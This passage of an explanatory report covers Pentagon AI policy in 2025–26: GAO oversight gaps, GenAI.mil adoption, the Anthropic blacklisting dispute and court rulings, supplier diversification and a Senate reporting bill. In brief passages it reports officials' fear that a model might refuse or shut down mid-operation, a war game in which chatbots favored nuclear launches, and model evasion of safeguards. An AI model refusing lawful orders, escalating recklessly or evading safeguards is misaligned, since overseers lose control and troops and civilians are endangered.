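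The gap in meetings began in late 2024, when Plumb was still in charge, so the departures of 2025 could not have started it, though they may have prolonged it. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk, which was presumably a safeguard too. The meetings also resumed in the month that Palmieri was due to leave and the office changed hands, which suggests that turnover alone had not stopped them.

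The link is stronger for staffing. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled only three, a figure central to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its move under Michael.

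Even so, having only three posts filled would be evidence of departures only if more had been filled before, and the program had already lacked a permanent head at times well before 2025. Changing priorities may matter as much as turnover. In January 2026, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the military uses securely and within the law, and he set up a team to remove barriers to adoption. Leaders who see safeguards mainly as obstacles might leave such posts empty even if nobody had resigned.

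GAO's survey gives some idea of how the policy worked in practice. Each of the ten organizations answered questions about one AI system between June and August 2025, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) lists the results:

- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.
- Seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know.
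- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, the six priorities it set in 2021.

Ten systems are a small fraction of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher, so GAO cautioned against applying the results to all of them. A single survey also can't show whether oversight was getting better or worse. And the Pentagon leaves much of the work to the services and agencies, so a requirement missing from a Navy project, for example, could be the Navy's failing and have little to do with departures from the CDAO.

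The audit shows that the office responsible for safeguards was short of staff and behind on its own plan, with 29 of 64 tasks unfinished in April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed it. The audit does not prove that departures caused every gap. GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations in an email, and both were still open in late October.

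## What has she reported about faster adoption and reliance on commercial AI firms?

Hegseth announced his new definition of responsible AI on January 12, 2026, a day when he spoke mostly about speed. In the six-page AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) released that day, he told senior leaders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. It could mean that a system pursues the goals its makers intended, as AI researchers use the word, or that offices agree with each other, as officials often use it.

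Hegseth wanted the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying them. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Future funding would depend mainly on how much people used a system and how much it helped their missions. DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026) covers his speech that day at SpaceX's launch site in Texas, where he said the Pentagon was done running "a peacetime science fair" while its rivals ran an arms race.

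He has a point about old models, since commercial AI improves so quickly that last year's version can be far behind. But 30 days is a short time to test a new model on military tasks. The Pentagon has also struggled to move that fast. It announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but troops didn't get it until the end of August.

### A million users

The Pentagon began buying from commercial AI firms before the strategy. In July 2025, the CDAO (2025) awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under a contract, so actual spending could be much lower. The Pentagon has since added models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to GenAI.mil, which opened that December. Officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude but never added it.

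Officials have mostly described the portal's success by counting its users. On February 2, DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026) reported 1.1 million unique users, a figure a Pentagon official gave Vincent. On February 19, Michael told reporters that the number was over 1.2 million out of 3 million and called this "extraordinary", DefenseScoop reported. By May 1 the department claimed more than 1.3 million, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Most of the growth therefore came in the portal's first eight weeks. In June, TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* reported about 1.5 million daily users. That is hard to reconcile with a total of 1.3 million people having ever used the portal a few weeks earlier, so the figure may be another running total rather than a daily count.

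A count of unique users includes everyone who tried the portal once and gave up, and people had strong reasons to log in at least once. Hegseth had told every member of the department to start using the portal immediately. The Navy made it mandatory, and the Air Force was shutting down its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, in favor of the portal.

Vincent and Lawrence's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (DefenseScoop, 2025) reports what users thought of the platform a week after its launch. Most spoke anonymously. An infantry corporal had used Gemini to help write his company's standard procedures and said it covered things he had not considered. A senior Army official thought it was one of the best models the military had given him. But a reservist found that its training plans lacked the military's own terms, and a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use it until someone told him which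 tasks it was for. Several people complained that they had received no training. A defense official said Gemini seemed to draw on stored web pages by default, which he called "catastrophic for accuracy". He added that most users would not know to look for the setting that turned this off.

These are first impressions from a small group, and some of the complaints soon became outdated. By February, tens of thousands of people had registered for online Gemini training, though they were only a few percent of the users Michael was counting. In July 2026, a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

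In Vincent's September story on the move away from Anthropic, an official who pays for Claude at home told her that 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox, yet in May the department had said its users deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Perhaps access varied between offices, or the official did not know about the feature. A count of the portal's users includes both this official and someone who saves hours with it every day, so it does not measure how useful the portal is.

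User numbers are an even poorer measure of safety. Some of the troops who spoke to Vincent and Lawrence wondered whether anyone should use a chatbot to write the risk assessment for a rifle range, and who would be to blame if it missed a hazard. An officer who did this would count as a user whether or not anyone caught the mistake. Usage can also rise because managers demand it. Another official told Vincent in September that staff could not bring in a product unless they had run it through AI at least once. That official wanted people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but under Hegseth's funding rule such orders could make a weak tool look strong.

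To find out whether the portal is useful, the Pentagon would need to compare the time taken and errors made on the same tasks with and without it. Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to TechRadar. He didn't estimate how many mistakes the report would contain.

### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was missing from GenAI.mil because of a dispute that Vincent has followed since February 2026. Claude had become the first frontier model on classified government networks, through Palantir and Amazon Web Services, and at the start of 2026 it was still the only one used in the Pentagon's classified work.

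In January, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Michael took it as a threat. He worried that the software might refuse to work during the next operation, and he warned Hegseth that the military had no alternative.

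The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic held out for two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human intervention. Vincent covered the final days in *Experts raise questions and concerns about Pentagon’s threat to blacklist Anthropic* (DefenseScoop, 2026). On Wednesday, February 25, DOD sent what a senior official called its "last and final offer", with a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on Thursday evening and offered to help with a smooth handover if the Pentagon dropped Claude. On Friday, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, a label the US usually reserves for foreign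 adversaries.

Most of the people Vincent interviewed for that story thought the designation went too far. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, noted that one of the laws involved concerns adversaries sabotaging military systems, and he could not see how Anthropic's limits would help them do that. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, was the most sympathetic to the Pentagon. He said it had every right to cancel a contract if it disliked the terms and buy elsewhere, but that using extraordinary powers to punish a company could drive other firms away.

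Michael said that 90% of classified work had moved to other models by September, including everything on Maven, and that he expected to finish that month. He is the only source for the figure, and Vincent doesn't explain what it counts. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he was unlikely to say otherwise in the middle of a lawsuit. If the figure is roughly right, the Pentagon replaced its only classified model in about six months, while using Claude in a war with Iran for part of that time. It was probably less locked in than Michael had feared in January.

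### Who should set the limits?

Michael's best argument is that Congress and the president make surveillance law and agencies write the detailed rules, so a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy that nobody elected it to make. "That is not democratic," he told reporters in February. He said he wanted guardrails too, as long as they suited military work. His case is also practical, since a commander can't plan around software that might not carry out an order because of a company's rules.

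Anthropic's published rules gave him some grounds for concern. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* noted that they barred the use of Claude to design weapons or to track anyone's location without consent, including for "battlefield management applications". Anthropic's military contracts must have allowed more, because the Pentagon was already using Claude to help plan operations.

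Amodei gave a two-part answer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. First, he said that current models are too unreliable to control weapons without endangering troops and civilians. This is an engineering claim, and the company that builds a model may well know more about its failures than the customer does. Second, he said that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about a person that reveal little until software combines them. If the law has gaps like this, a promise to obey it protects people less than it seems to.

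Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use, so the disagreement was mainly over who should have the final say. On surveillance, Michael's appeal to Congress is strong in principle, since Congress can fix weak laws by passing better ones. It works less well for autonomous weapons, because the main rules on them are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite without a vote. A company that declines to sell something is not governing the country if the government can buy it from someone else, but in February the government could not do that for classified work.

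Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, thinks contracts are the wrong place to settle such questions. In the university's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), she describes "regulation by contract", in which the Pentagon and its suppliers set the rules for military AI deal by deal. Her criticism applies to "all lawful purposes" as much as to Anthropic's exceptions, since both are contract terms.

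Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown researcher and former Navy officer, wanted the Pentagon and Anthropic to keep talking. She told DefenseScoop in February that she would understand the Pentagon's anger if Anthropic had insisted on its own rules. But she hoped the company was instead asking what the military was trying to do and how to help it do that safely with a technology that "fails in unpredictable ways". She thought many of the concerns would disappear in conversation, and that the negotiation had become "a show".

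One episode supports her. A defense official claimed that Amodei, when asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile, replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had already agreed to missile defense. More talks might have settled cases like this one, but it is harder to see how they would have settled who decides when the two sides still disagree.

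### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged their use in separate courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the official record behind the government's actions "slim".

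On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found Hegseth's decision reasonable. The majority accepted his worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

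Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting the company, which Vincent reported the next day. They argued that the security finding was a pretext, since Hegseth had announced the penalty on social media before his department had completed the paperwork. They also objected that DOD had never explained why it needed mass domestic surveillance. They warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over such designations. Vincent calls the group bipartisan, though the three members she names, Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, all held their top posts under Democratic presidents.

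Vincent wrote in her October story that Hegseth "officially" designated the company in February. He gave the order that month but made the formal determination on March 3, the date given in an April court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The distinction matters because the former officials' argument about pretext depends on the announcement having come before the formal determination.

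The request for a rehearing was still pending on November 20, with no sign of a decision by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. For now the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, and Anthropic remains shut out of military contracts.

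### Do more suppliers mean less dependence?

Michael has said it is a mistake to rely on any single model because the leading company may change from month to month. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department did not tell DefenseScoop which of them were already cleared to operate there.

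Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher who used to advise the Pentagon, called the agreements "a step in the right direction". She said that having several models would keep the military from being stuck with one vendor, and that users who compared the models' answers would learn that AI systems differ. She added that people would need training against automation bias, the habit of leaving too much to a machine.

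Some of the eight companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, are included mainly to provide the computing infrastructure that models run on, not to replace Claude, so a fault at one of them could disable several models at once. Different models can also share a weakness. In a war game at King's College London, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all quickly favored launching nuclear weapons, so a commander who switched between them might get the same bad advice.

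Having more suppliers also gives the Pentagon more power over each of them. Michael has said he wants to give every company "the same exact terms". A firm that objects to a military use will then find it much harder to hold out, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor. That is good for reliability, and Michael would say it is good for democracy, but it also removes a check on the military that, whatever its faults, existed in February.

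Meanwhile, the Pentagon was committing itself further to Palantir. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) describes a March 9, 2026, memo in which Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own line in the defense budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. Palantir's May 2024 contract for Maven was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

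Probasco told DefenseScoop that the new status would push the military services to organize training and maintenance. She also worried that it might "squash the innovation", since Maven had grown quickly partly because it had little structure. A former senior defense official was more concerned about Palantir's position. If Maven became the military's only command-and-control platform, the official said, that "would lock them in for a decade".

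This evidence suggests that the Pentagon has reduced its dependence on any single model maker but not on commercial AI firms as a group. It removed Claude from Maven within months, but removing Maven itself would be far harder because commands around the world run daily operations on it. Hegseth's January strategy partly addresses this by ordering that AI systems have open interfaces, so that other companies can replace components without the main contractor's help. How far Palantir complies with that order will probably matter more than the number of chatbots the Pentagon can choose from.

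### The Senate bill

With more companies inside its networks, the Pentagon has more suppliers whose security it needs to understand. In October 2026, the senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed to make the largest of them report to it regularly. Their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. According to Vincent, the defense secretary would have 180 days to write rules under which those companies must:

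- describe their security measures and who has access to their models' weights, the numerical values that training produces and that a thief would need to copy a model
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions
- report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report significant vulnerabilities or worrying behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is "material"
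- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate

The seven days start only when a problem turns out to be material, and a company might take its time deciding whether it is. The 2025 contracts would meet the $100 million threshold if officials measure it by a contract's ceiling, but perhaps not if they measure it by what they have actually spent.

The bill would make reporting compulsory but its guidance for contractors voluntary. A company could therefore tell the Pentagon about a weak security practice and continue it without violating the bill. The Pentagon could still switch suppliers, which is easier when it has several. Gillibrand told Vincent that the military was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", but the duties Vincent lists apply to the companies. None of those duties would limit the Pentagon's own use of a model, including the two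 uses that Anthropic refused.
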